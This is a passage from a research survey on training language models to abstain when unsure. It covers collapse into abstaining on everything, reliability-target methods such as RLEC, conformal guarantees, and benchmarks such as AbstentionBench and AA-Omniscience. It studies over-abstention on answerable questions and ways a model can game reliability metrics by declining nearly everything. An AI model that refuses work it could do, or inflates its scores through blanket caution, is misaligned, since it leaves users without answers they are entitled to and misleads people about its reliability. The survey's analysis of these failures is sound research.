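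The medical models from the same project are harder to classify. At λ = 10 they abstained on nearly all questions, which would be correct if their answers rarely had at least a 91% chance of being right. Only a test that forces the model to answer, like Che and colleagues' test, can distinguish a model that has collapsed into abstaining on everything from one that abstains because its answers would rarely be accurate enough.

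### Whether an adjustable weight would help

A soft constraint with a Lagrange multiplier could plausibly prevent collapse, because μ starts near zero. At first the model gets about the same reward as under ordinary RLVR, so it has time to become more accurate. The penalty rises only while too many answers are wrong. If accuracy improves faster than the threshold rises, answering everything never becomes a losing policy and the first condition never holds.

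But a multiplier can't undo a collapse. When the model abstains on everything, the shares of correct and wrong answers are both zero, so μ stays at the level that caused the collapse. Even if μ fell, the vanishing gradient would keep the model abstaining for a long time. Collapse took ten updates in Che and colleagues' experiments, so a multiplier that adjusts slowly may not change in time to prevent it.

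GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards makes the outcome harder to predict. In groups with two outcomes, raising the multiplier μ doesn't change the advantages, so μ could keep rising with little effect on the model. The cap on the equivalent penalty limits the harm but still allows thresholds far above the accuracy of many untrained models.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who tried an adaptive fallback reward in mathematics and found that models nearly stopped abstaining, rather than abstaining on everything. They set the reward for abstaining to a fraction of the current success rate, so that it would never exceed the average reward for an attempt. The 1.7B model almost stopped abstaining by around update 260. The 4B model abstained on about 30% of problems for a while, then fell below 0.5% around update 850. This shows that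 adapting a reward doesn't by itself make training stable. A reliability constraint would behave differently, though, because the growing number of errors would raise the penalty. Deliberative Searcher's adjustable weight avoided a collapse into low confidence, but that model always gave an answer, so its reward for correct answers never disappeared.

An experiment to settle the question could train one model on a mixture like Che and colleagues', without dividing by the standard deviation, in three ways: with a multiplier, with a fixed penalty equal to the multiplier's final value, and with a preset schedule of the penalties from the multiplier run. If the multiplier and the schedule both avoided collapse, the small initial penalty would explain why. If only the multiplier did, responding to the model's errors would matter too. Each version would need several runs, because the difference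 between a brief dip and 6,000 updates without an answer may depend on chance. Forcing the model to answer easy questions would show whether it was abstaining on things it knew. Restarting the multiplier from a model that had already collapsed would test whether it can recover.

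## Whether one model can meet a stated reliability target

A model that has learned to abstain without collapsing usually has a single level of caution. Users may want to set that level themselves, writing "answer only if you are at least 80% sure" in one prompt and "at least 95%" in the next. A model meets such a confidence target, p, if its selective accuracy under that instruction is at least p. Users then don't need a confidence report or software to apply a threshold.

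Researchers disagree about whether one model can learn to meet any reliability target it is given. Mohamadi and colleagues argued in *Honesty over Accuracy* that limited capacity forces a model to specialize in one penalty. Wu and colleagues tried to train one model to meet every target, but failed and attributed the failure to optimization. With RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), He and colleagues report success, and they trace the earlier failure to two faults in the training setup.

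### Capacity or training?

Under Chow's rule, a model with an accurate estimate q of its chance of being right only has to compare q with the cut-off p, which should take little capacity. The capacity argument therefore holds only if the penalty changes more than the cut-off. Mohamadi and colleagues claim that models trained with different penalties also learn different ways of answering.

Results on MATH offer some support for training a separate model for each penalty. The experiment compared these fixed-penalty models with one RLCR model, whose answers were released only when its stated confidence reached the matching threshold. At λ = 10, the fixed-penalty model gave 62.9% correct and 2.8% wrong answers, while the RLCR model gave 42.7% and 2.6%. At λ = 1 the two were close. But the RLCR model released almost exactly the same answers at thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83, so its confidence values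 were too coarse to follow the penalty. The comparison also changes both the training method and the number of models, so it is a poor test of a single model's capacity.

In a second, more direct test, Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with the penalty λ drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. The model abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate increased by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the specialist models. A model trained at a fixed λ of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better. They explain that a model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same expected reward as it would under the average penalty, so training can settle on behavior suited to that average unless the model learns that the stated value affects its reward.

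Their published scores show that the model had little incentive to make that discovery. Averaged over the five penalties, the λ = 2 specialist earned 0.654 points per question. Switching to the best specialist for each penalty would have earned 0.685. The difference is only 0.03 points, probably because the model already solved nearly 90% of these problems. The current version of the paper calls training a single model to follow the penalty an open optimization problem, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a single model lacks the capacity to do this.

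### Explicit Risk Thresholding

Wu and colleagues called their attempt Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT). For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt along with the scoring rule, a ternary reward with a penalty of t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024 every 10 updates through update 60.

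The model abstained about equally often regardless of the threshold in the prompt. It declined too many problems even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and at that threshold it was often less accurate than a model trained with the ordinary binary reward. Wrong answers became rarer during training, but the ratio of correct to wrong answers didn't improve as the threshold rose. Wu and colleagues concluded that sampling thresholds creates a "noisy optimization landscape", and they moved on to confidence reports.

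Sixty updates may have been too few, and the reward may also be part of the problem. Its penalty is 9 at t = 0.9, 99 at t = 0.99 and 999 at t = 0.999, and the average over all thresholds is infinite. A model that ignored the threshold would therefore do best by abstaining unless it was certain. This fits the excess abstention at t = 0, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have removed much of the effect of the penalty's size.

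That division is the first fault He and colleagues identify. When they reproduced ERT, the abstention curves for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 almost coincided throughout training. The penalty's size still has some effect when a group contains all three outcomes, which should happen more often in larger groups, but doubling the group size from 8 responses to 16 didn't separate the curves.

But removing the division can't be the whole explanation. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained their single model without it, using Dr. GRPO, and the model still responded only weakly. Although He and colleagues cite the capacity argument, they don't discuss that run. The Dr. GRPO run lasted 150 updates on problems the model mostly solved, whereas RLEC's training ran for nearly 600 on a harder mixture, so either difference could explain the gap.

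### How RLEC scales the reward

RLEC starts from the same reward as ERT, with a penalty of p/(1 − p). The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, without the division. Larger penalties therefore produce larger updates, so a few groups with high targets can dominate the gradient and make training unstable.

He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − p)^b, where b is a number they call the stability coefficient. A correct answer earns (1 − p)^b, a wrong one −p(1 − p)^(b−1) and an abstention 0. If q is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

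(1 − p)^(b−1) × (q − p).

The first factor is always positive, so answering pays exactly when q > p, whatever the value of b. The coefficient changes only how strongly each target affects training:

| Target p | b | Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Gap between correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |

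With b = 1 the gap is always 1, which brings back part of the original problem. In a group with six correct and two wrong answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75, whether the target is 0.5 or 0.9. The advantages depend on the target only in groups that include an abstention. With b = 0, they depend on it in any group that contains both a wrong answer and another outcome, but penalties can reach 9. RLEC raises b linearly from 0 to 1 over training, so the model gets the strong signal early and smaller updates later.

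The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Half of the 30,000 training questions came from competition mathematics, and half came from the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs that was also used in RLCR. In 10% of cases, the reliability target was 0 and abstaining counted as a wrong answer. In the rest, the target was a random value up to 0.9. The model was prompted to answer only if it was at least that confident, with no mention of points.

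### Responding to the target

He and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks at ten targets, from 0 to 0.9. Three benchmarks covered mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024), three covered knowledge or reading (HotpotQA, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified) and two covered science (GPQA and four subjects from MMLU-Pro). As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% and its selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ordinary RLVR, TruthRL's reward or ERT hardly changed. This is good evidence that a single 4B model can follow the target in the prompt, and it refutes the capacity argument in its strong form. The five caution prompts in GracefulRL's training also support this conclusion.

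A finer test used AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with targets 0.01 apart and 1,024 responses per problem at each target. Abstention rose steadily with the target, apart from small fluctuations. At low targets, abstaining removed many wrong answers and almost no correct ones. The trend continued up to 0.95, beyond the range used in training. The large number of responses removes most of the sampling noise, but the test covers only 60 problems, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of question.

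How the model responds to a reliability target also depends on how capable it is. When He and colleagues gave the 30B model four times as much space for reasoning, in both training and testing, its accuracy on AIME 2024 at a target of 0 rose from 27% to 39%. On held-out competition problems, it abstained less at a target of 0.9 than the version with less space.

The ablations support He and colleagues' account of why the model responds, but give less support to the schedule. Putting the division back made the curves for different targets overlap again. The results for different values of b, using the 4B model, were:

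| b | How training separated the targets | Accuracy at p = 0 | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early, with sharp swings in abstention | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Only after about 400 updates | 57.2% | 0.8 |
| 1 | Hardly at all | 58.3% | 2.9 |
| Rising from 0 to 1 | Around the middle of training, then steadily | 57.4% | 1.3 |

The shortfall is how many percentage points selective accuracy falls below the target, averaged over the ten targets, with 0 for any target the model meets. Both fixed values below 1 had slightly smaller shortfalls than the schedule. He and colleagues prefer the schedule because it preserved accuracy better, especially on AIME (19.8% compared with about 16%). With one training run per setting, differences this small could be chance. The model with b = 1 also had a smaller shortfall than ordinary RLVR's 4.9 points, even though it barely distinguished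 between the targets. A model can reduce its shortfall just by becoming more cautious overall, so a low shortfall doesn't show that it follows instructions.

### Meeting the target

The 4B model responded to a target of 0.9 but did not meet it, reaching a selective accuracy of 81%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 41 correct and 10 wrong answers. To reach 90% without losing any correct answers, it would have had to decline more than half of the questions it got wrong.

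The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. The table gives each RLEC model's accuracy at a target of 0, where it has to answer, and the average shortfall in percentage points for RLVR and RLEC:

| | 4B: accuracy | 4B: RLVR | 4B: RLEC | 30B: accuracy | 30B: RLVR | 30B: RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 0 | 0 | 94.8% | 0 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 70.5% | 2.7 | 0 | 78.6% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
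| AIME 2024 | 19.8% | 25.8 | 9.0 | 27.3% | 22.1 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 67.6% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 66.6% | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.4% | 3.2 | 1.5 | 76.7% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPQA | 36.2% | 17.5 | 15.7 | 47.1% | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 14.2% | 29.2 | 25.9 | 20.0% | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 4.8% | 38.9 | 38.1 | 8.3% | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| All questions pooled | 57.4% | 4.9 | 1.3 | 64.1% | 4.5 | 0.1 |

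GSM8K is too easy to be a useful test, because a model that answers over 90% of its questions correctly meets every target without abstaining. The most impressive result is on AIME, where the 30B model met all ten targets even though it solved only 27% of the problems when it had to answer. The 4B model's shortfall of 9.0 on AIME is exactly what a model would get if it met every target up to 0.8 and answered nothing at 0.9, because He and colleagues count accuracy as 0 when a model gives no answers.

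On the factual benchmarks, the target stated in the prompt was a poor guide to how accurate the answers would be. The 30B model's shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified implies that, averaged over the targets above 0, only about 9% of its answers were correct, hardly more than the 8.3% it got right when it had to answer everything. A user who asked for 90% certainty would have received mostly wrong answers. The model reduced the number of wrong answers by declining many questions, but it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

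The 30B model's pooled shortfall of 0.1 points means that its selective accuracy over the whole mixture missed the targets by about one point in total. This figure is easy to misread because surpluses on easy benchmarks offset failures on hard ones, just as they do under a soft constraint.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with an RLCR model whose answers they released only if its stated confidence was at least p. At 4 billion parameters, RLCR had a pooled shortfall of 9.0 points, compared with 1.3 for RLEC. Here too, a model that meets nine targets and gives no answers at the tenth would have a shortfall of 9.0, so the difference is probably due to RLCR giving no answers at 0.9 rather than giving unreliable ones. RLCR scored higher than RLEC, 0.235 to 0.214, on a measure that gives 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one.

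At 30 billion parameters, RLEC had a smaller shortfall than RLCR (0.1 against 2.5 points) and a better score (0.261 against 0.236). Their risk–coverage curves were nearly the same, however, so RLEC was no better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its advantage was a wider range of settings, since it could reach lower coverage and responded to steps of 0.01, while RLCR's stated confidence varied only in steps of 0.1.

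### What the inequality assumes

If a model answers only when its chance of being right, q, exceeds the target p, its selective accuracy is above p. But a trained model has to act on an estimate of q, and this holds only if the estimate is right on average among questions the model can't distinguish. Suppose a model can't distinguish familiar questions, which it has a 90% chance of getting right, from misleading ones, where its chance is 30%. If nine in ten training questions are familiar, answering every question gives 84% accuracy. At a target of 80%, the reward correctly favors answering all of them, and the model meets the target without an accurate estimate of q for any single question.

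If three quarters of a user's questions are misleading, the same policy has a selective accuracy of 45%. The target in the instruction is still 80%, and the model's behavior does not reveal the change. Training can correct an estimate only for the mixture of questions used in training. RLEC's training included mathematics and questions with supporting text, but no questions to be answered from memory alone, which may partly explain the failures on SimpleQA-Verified and AA-Omniscience. He and colleagues acknowledge that their objective gives no guarantee in practice and that a shift in the questions can weaken compliance further.

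A developer could choose the number in the prompt by testing. If a prompt of 0.95 produced 90% selective accuracy on held-out questions, the software could insert 0.95 whenever a user asked for 90%. RLEC's fine control makes this practical on mathematics. It wouldn't help on SimpleQA-Verified unless some setting made the answers the model still gave much more accurate.

### What held-out data can guarantee

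Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, combine constrained reinforcement learning with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Their system works as follows:

1. A small, cheap model (LLaMA-2-7B or LLaMA-3.2-3B) answers the question.
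2. GPT-4o judges the answer and supplies its own if it disagrees.
3. A small policy network gives a probability to each of three actions, which are to return the small model's answer, return GPT-4o's answer, or try another round, up to four in all.
4. The system takes every action whose probability is above a cut-off and collects the resulting answers in a set.

Training reduces the cost of the model calls while keeping coverage above a minimum. Coverage here means the share of questions for which the set contains the true answer, not the share of questions answered. After each training question, the algorithm adjusts the cut-off according to whether the set contained the true answer. After training, Si and colleagues fix the final cut-off using 200 held-out questions with known answers.

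With a coverage target of 90%, the system reached 90.2% on 200 HotpotQA test questions with LLaMA-2-7B. The whole test cost 6.6 cents, compared with 7.8 cents for a version that trained the policy first and added the conformal step afterwards. But the coverage guarantee doesn't promise a single answer that is correct 90% of the time, for two reasons. First, a question counts as covered if no sequence of actions would have produced the true answer, so questions that neither model can answer don't count against the system. Second, the system returns sets of answers, which contained 2.35 answers on average. If the answers in each set all differ, at most one per set can be correct, so no more than about 38% of the returned answers were correct.

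The fixed cut-off also loses its guarantee if later questions differ from the held-out ones. If the system keeps adjusting the cut-off, its long-run coverage approaches the target for any sequence of questions. This requires the system to learn the true answer after each question, as a forecasting service might but a medical adviser usually wouldn't. Even then, coverage can be poor for a while after the questions change.

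Chance-constrained inference, proposed by Mohandas, avoids the dependence on earlier questions, because it samples answers to each new question and releases one only if a statistical bound on that question's error rate is low enough. After n sampled answers, with an observed error rate r, the true rate is at most

r + √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The bound holds for all n at once, so the system can check it after every answer and stop as soon as the result is clear.

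A guarantee for each question is closer to what a user means by "at least 90% sure", since easy questions can't make up for hard ones. It doesn't assume that the questions stay the same, but it does assume that the samples are independent and that a check recognizes errors. If a model is wrong 30% of the time on some question and the check catches only a third of those errors, the observed error rate will be about 10%, and the procedure can approve answers that are wrong 30% of the time. The check may well be weak on a new subject, so a change in the questions can still make the guarantee fail.

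### An experiment that would decide it

The remaining dispute over capacity is whether one model does as well as several specialists, each trained with a fixed penalty. He et al. didn't compare RLEC with such specialists, and Mohamadi et al.'s comparison used a single model that had barely learned to follow the penalty. A fair experiment would train the single model and the specialists from the same base model on the same questions, give each specialist as many updates as the single model, and compare correct and wrong answers at every target. If capacity is the limit, the specialists' advantage should shrink as the base model grows. If optimization is the limit, longer training or a better reward should close the gap without a larger model. Running RLEC on problems that the model already solves 90% of the time would also show whether the weak incentive explains the earlier failure.

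Reliability needs a different test, one that reports results separately for each kind of question and includes some kinds that were kept out of training. The test also needs about 500 answers for an observed selective accuracy of 92% to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 90%. Collecting that many answers may take thousands of questions when the target is strict. Several training runs would show whether a developer can count on the result.

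A model could still pass by answering only trivial questions. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues also require that a model forced to answer the questions it declined at a target p would get less than a share p of them right. By a rough calculation from the pooled figures, RLEC's 4B model could have solved about a third of the questions it declined at 0.9, so it easily meets this condition. It fails at 0.9 because it still answers too many questions incorrectly.

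## What caution costs in correct answers, and whether it transfers

A cautious model usually gives fewer correct answers than a bold one, and whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose three models face the same 100 questions. The last three columns give their scores when a wrong answer loses λ points:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
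|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60 | 20 | −140 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 79 | 95% | 20 | 19 | 15 |

A beats B only if λ is below 1/3, because it gives 10 more correct answers but also 30 more wrong ones. C beats B only if λ is above 3.3, because it gives 9 fewer wrong answers but also 30 fewer correct ones. A quiz app could reasonably use A, and a service that checks drug doses could reasonably use C.

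The column for λ = 1 is TruthRL's truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. A and C score almost the same, 20 and 19, although A gives 40 wrong answers and C gives one. Selective accuracy ranks C first but does not count its 79 abstentions.

Some scores are designed to balance the two concerns. For SimpleQA, OpenAI uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of selective accuracy and the share of all questions answered correctly. A scores 0.60, B 0.63 and C 0.33. But the F-score's implicit penalty for errors is smaller for models with lower scores, so they gain more by guessing. Another answer raises the F-score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. B therefore gains by answering any question it has more than a 31% chance of getting right, while for C the threshold is 17%.

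The three models may be equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If A stated its confidence, 50 of its 60 most confident answers might be correct, and 20 of its 21 most confident. Raising the confidence threshold for answering would then give A the same results as B, and raising it further would give the same results as C. All three models would lie on one risk–coverage curve, which shows the share of answers that are wrong at each level of coverage. A fourth model with 45 correct and 15 wrong answers would lie above that curve, and it would be worse than B whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

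Comparing whole curves is therefore fairer than comparing single points, because it distinguishes better judgment from a different threshold for answering. But a model that abstains on its own gives only one point. Developers can get more points by training it with several penalties or prompting it for several levels of caution.

### Declined questions and lost ability

Training a model to abstain can reduce its correct answers in two ways. The model may decline questions it could have answered, or it may become worse at solving them. Prompting the model to answer more often, or lowering its threshold for answering, can recover correct answers lost in the first way but not the second.

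Forcing a model to answer shows whether abstention caused a drop in correct answers. Che and colleagues' collapsed models still answered nearly all easy questions correctly when forced to, so abstention explained almost all of the drop. By contrast, RLCR models always answer, so abstention couldn't have caused the late-training drop in AIME accuracy that Arora and colleagues observed.

GracefulRL's loss of 3.1 points on AIME is the difference between the same model's scores under bold and cautious prompts. This isolates the effect of abstaining, so it doesn't include any ability the model may have lost by learning five levels of caution at once. Measuring that loss would require comparing the model under the bold prompt with a separate model trained only to answer correctly.

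More training can recover some of the correct answers lost to caution. Arora and colleagues tested GracefulRL's 4B model after 200, 400 and 800 updates, and after each doubling it gave more correct answers at the same error rate. However, a model trained without caution would probably improve with more training too.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline questions that have no answer. For the questions that do have one, they reported the shares answered correctly and declined, and the selective accuracy. An ablation shows what the unanswerable training questions cost, in percent:

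| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 32.0 | 67.8 |
| With unanswerable questions | 57.2 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 71.9 |

On answerable questions, the method produces about ten fewer correct answers per 100 than the same training without unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserves performance on answerable questions because they compare it with the untrained model, which got only 48.8% right.

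These figures don't show why the model gave fewer correct answers. If its ability stayed the same, it would have answered about half of the newly declined questions correctly, so it did not choose well which questions to decline. It may instead have lost some ability and declined questions it couldn't solve. Selective accuracy could rise in either case. Forcing the model to answer the declined questions would show which explanation is right.

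### AbstentionBench

A model may also be cautious only on the kind of question it trained on. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled a broad test from 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions. It covers six reasons to abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
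- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

In one example of an unanswerable question, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. For three of the mathematics and science sets, the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The datasets also include answerable questions. A language model judges whether each response is an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

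The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that are appropriate, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Among the 20 models tested, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknown facts to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

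Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, were worse at abstaining than the models they were built on, with abstention 24% lower on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. But both models learned from written examples of reasoning, not directly from a reward, so the drop can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

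Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Supervised training and preference training mostly raised recall, except on questions with missing context, and the RLVR stage then lowered it. The drop after RLVR agrees with *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, which reports a fall in refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems.

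More reasoning didn't help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its recall stayed flat on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often included doubts, but the model still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models fail to act on this information.

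If so, part of the problem is the final decision to answer, which should be easier to change than the ability to notice a defect. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Does caution from mathematics carry over?

Arora and colleagues tested GracefulRL's 4B model on AbstentionBench after training it only on competition mathematics. They used up to 500 questions from each dataset, 8,220 in all, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. The average F1 rose from 0.472 with the c = 0.2 prompt to 0.677 with the most cautious prompt, c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, scored 0.590.

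The rise from 0.472 shows that the prompts still affect the model's behavior outside mathematics, but much of it could come from declining more questions of every kind, so it's weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks. Over the pooled questions, a model that declined a random half would have an F1 of about 0.47, and one that declined everything would score about 0.62, which is higher than the instruction-tuned model's score. The comparison is approximate because the published figures are averages over datasets.

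A single F1 value also doesn't show how many answerable questions a model declines. With this mix of questions, one model could reach 0.677 by declining 80% of the unanswerable questions and 46% of the answerable ones, and another by declining 60% and 14%. Most users would much prefer the second model. F1 doesn't measure whether the answers a model gives are correct, either.

The comparison with the instruction-tuned model is also flawed because the researchers counted abstentions differently for the two models. GracefulRL's prompt offered "I don't know" as a response, and they counted only exact matches of that phrase. For the instruction-tuned model, they used a language-model judge that also accepts caveats and partial answers as abstentions. Arora and colleagues call the result a hint of generalization, which is about right.

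Transfer can also fail. The larger RLEC model from He and colleagues met nearly all its reliability targets on mathematics but missed them widely on factual questions that it had to answer from memory.

### Too hard or impossible to answer

AbstentionBench counts very hard mathematics problems as answerable, so a small model loses precision when it declines one, even if its answer would almost certainly have been wrong. Arora and colleagues point out that GracefulRL learned to decline such problems, so the benchmark may understate how well GracefulRL abstains.

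As models improve, they should decline fewer questions for being too hard, since a question too hard for one model can be easy for another. But even the best model should decline a question that has no answer, and a useful response explains what is missing so the user can supply it.

Rewards based on a model's own failures teach it to decline hard problems without anyone labeling them, but the model needs examples of unanswerable questions to learn to recognize those. About 30% of Abstain-R1's training questions are unanswerable ones from the Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) dataset, and it rewards the model both for abstaining and for explaining why. In one of its examples, the user defines a number x and asks for x² + y without defining y, so the model should reply "I don't know" and point out that y is undefined.

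Training starts from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model first learns from 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then trains with GRPO. Apart from a point for the correct format, the rewards are:

| Question | Correct answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0.3, or 1 with the right explanation | 0 |

A small language model compares the explanation with a reference to decide whether it is right.

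On an answerable question, "I don't know" earns less than a wrong answer under this reward, so a model that knows an answer exists but can't find it does better by guessing. Suppose instead that the model can't solve a question and estimates a probability u that it has no answer. A guess earns 0, while an abstention with the right explanation earns 2u − 1 on average. Abstaining therefore earns more than guessing only if u is above 0.5, or above 0.77 without the right explanation.

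Liang and colleagues chose this penalty to prevent excessive refusals. Without it, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones, and its accuracy on answerable questions was only 46.1%. A reward meant for both kinds of question would need to give some credit for declining an answerable question the model can't solve, as REIN and AWA-RL do.

On Abstain-Test, the researchers' own set of about 2,900 questions, the trained model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training. It correctly explained the problem with 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52.2% and correctly explained the problem with 46.5%, but it correctly answered 78.6% of the answerable questions, compared with 57.2% for the trained model.

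Most of Abstain-Test comes from the same datasets as the model's worked examples, which gives the model an advantage over DeepSeek-R1. On Abstain-QA, which the model had not seen in training, its refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%. It declined 91.4% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, up from 82.3% before training. Caution therefore transferred to new datasets, but the gains were much smaller than on Abstain-Test.

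Prompting a larger model may be enough for some uses. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined 66.2% of Abstain-Test's unanswerable questions and explained 60.1% correctly. It answered 70.8% of answerable questions correctly. The trained model's advantage is that it has less than a tenth as many parameters, which matters if computation is expensive.

### Frontier models on AA-Omniscience

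*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large commercial models decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. The researchers built the test at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without a search engine or other tools. The researchers instruct them to answer only if they are confident, and tell them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

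The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses λ = 1, like TruthRL's truthfulness score. The prompt doesn't include this penalty. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among responses that are not fully correct.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* soon reported a new leader with 13 points, and by March 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33.

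In the October 2026 standings, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it, and easier questions can't explain the rise. The published scores and rates imply these approximate results per 100 questions:

| Model | Standings | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score |
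|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Launch | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Launch | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Launch | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

Here too, the ranking depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers of any model, but also about 17 more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, so it is the better choice only if λ is below about 0.5. At launch, GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score. GPT-5 would have scored higher at any λ below about 0.8.

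A model can raise its net score by knowing more, without becoming more cautious. Claude Fable 5.1 scores far above Claude 4.1 Opus mainly because it knows more. Of the questions it didn't get fully right, it answered about 69% wrongly, compared with about 49% for the older model, although the newer question set is harder. Carbon improved in both knowledge and caution, with more correct answers than any other model at its launch and a hallucination rate of 11%.

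Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the October standings, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and got between 2% and 4% wrong. It would be preferable to Carbon only if one wrong answer cancelled out about four or more correct ones. The hallucination rate is misleading by itself because a model can lower it by declining almost every question.

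Kalai and colleagues argued that hallucination would persist while the main leaderboards rewarded guessing. One widely used ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now gives models some credit for not guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of the index's nine tests. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on that test contributes 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate 5%.

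If the index uses these percentages directly, its penalty for errors also depends on the model. For a model with 60% correct and 5% wrong answers, replacing an abstention with an error lowers the index about 1.5 times as much as replacing one with a correct answer raises it. For a model with 20% correct and 10% wrong answers, the ratio is about 0.7. The index therefore encourages more caution in models that already answer many questions correctly.

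These scores don't show how developers trained their models. A low hallucination rate could come from a reward for abstaining, from supervised examples, or from closely following an instruction that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Developers of some open models have described their training in enough detail to check. DeepSeek-R1's reward for mathematics gave no credit for abstaining, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3's published training data contained too few questions with missing context. Explaining why Carbon declines more questions than Fable would require similar detail about both models, and ideally two versions of one model trained identically except for the reward.
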